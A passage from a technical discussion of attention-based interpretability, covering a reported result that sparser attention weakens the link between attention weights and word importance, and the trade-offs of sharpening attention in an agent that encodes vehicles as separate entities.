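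On the same reviews, the correlation between attention weights and the measured importance of the words fell as Meister and colleagues made attention sparser. They suggest that sparsity encourages the network to spread information over more positions before the attention layer. They also report a strong negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance. This would normally mean that importance became more concentrated, but they describe it as becoming more spread out, which makes the result harder to interpret. They note that *The Explanation Game* found sparsity helpful for its own method of explaining predictions.

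These classifiers mix words before attending to them. If our agent instead encodes each vehicle separately, a weight of zero keeps that vehicle out of this head's output, but the vehicle can still pass through other heads or a residual path. Testing whether the sharper map is faithful therefore requires changing the vehicles, as it does for the diffuse map.

Sharpening attention may also remove useful averaging. If the 16 entities are independent readings of the same quantity, each with an error of standard deviation 1, their mean has an error of standard deviation 0.25. Attending to only one reading makes the error four times as large, though the attention map looks much clearer. The penalty or new weighting rule also changes what the network learns, so the clearer map describes a different agent, which may make decisions differently from the original.
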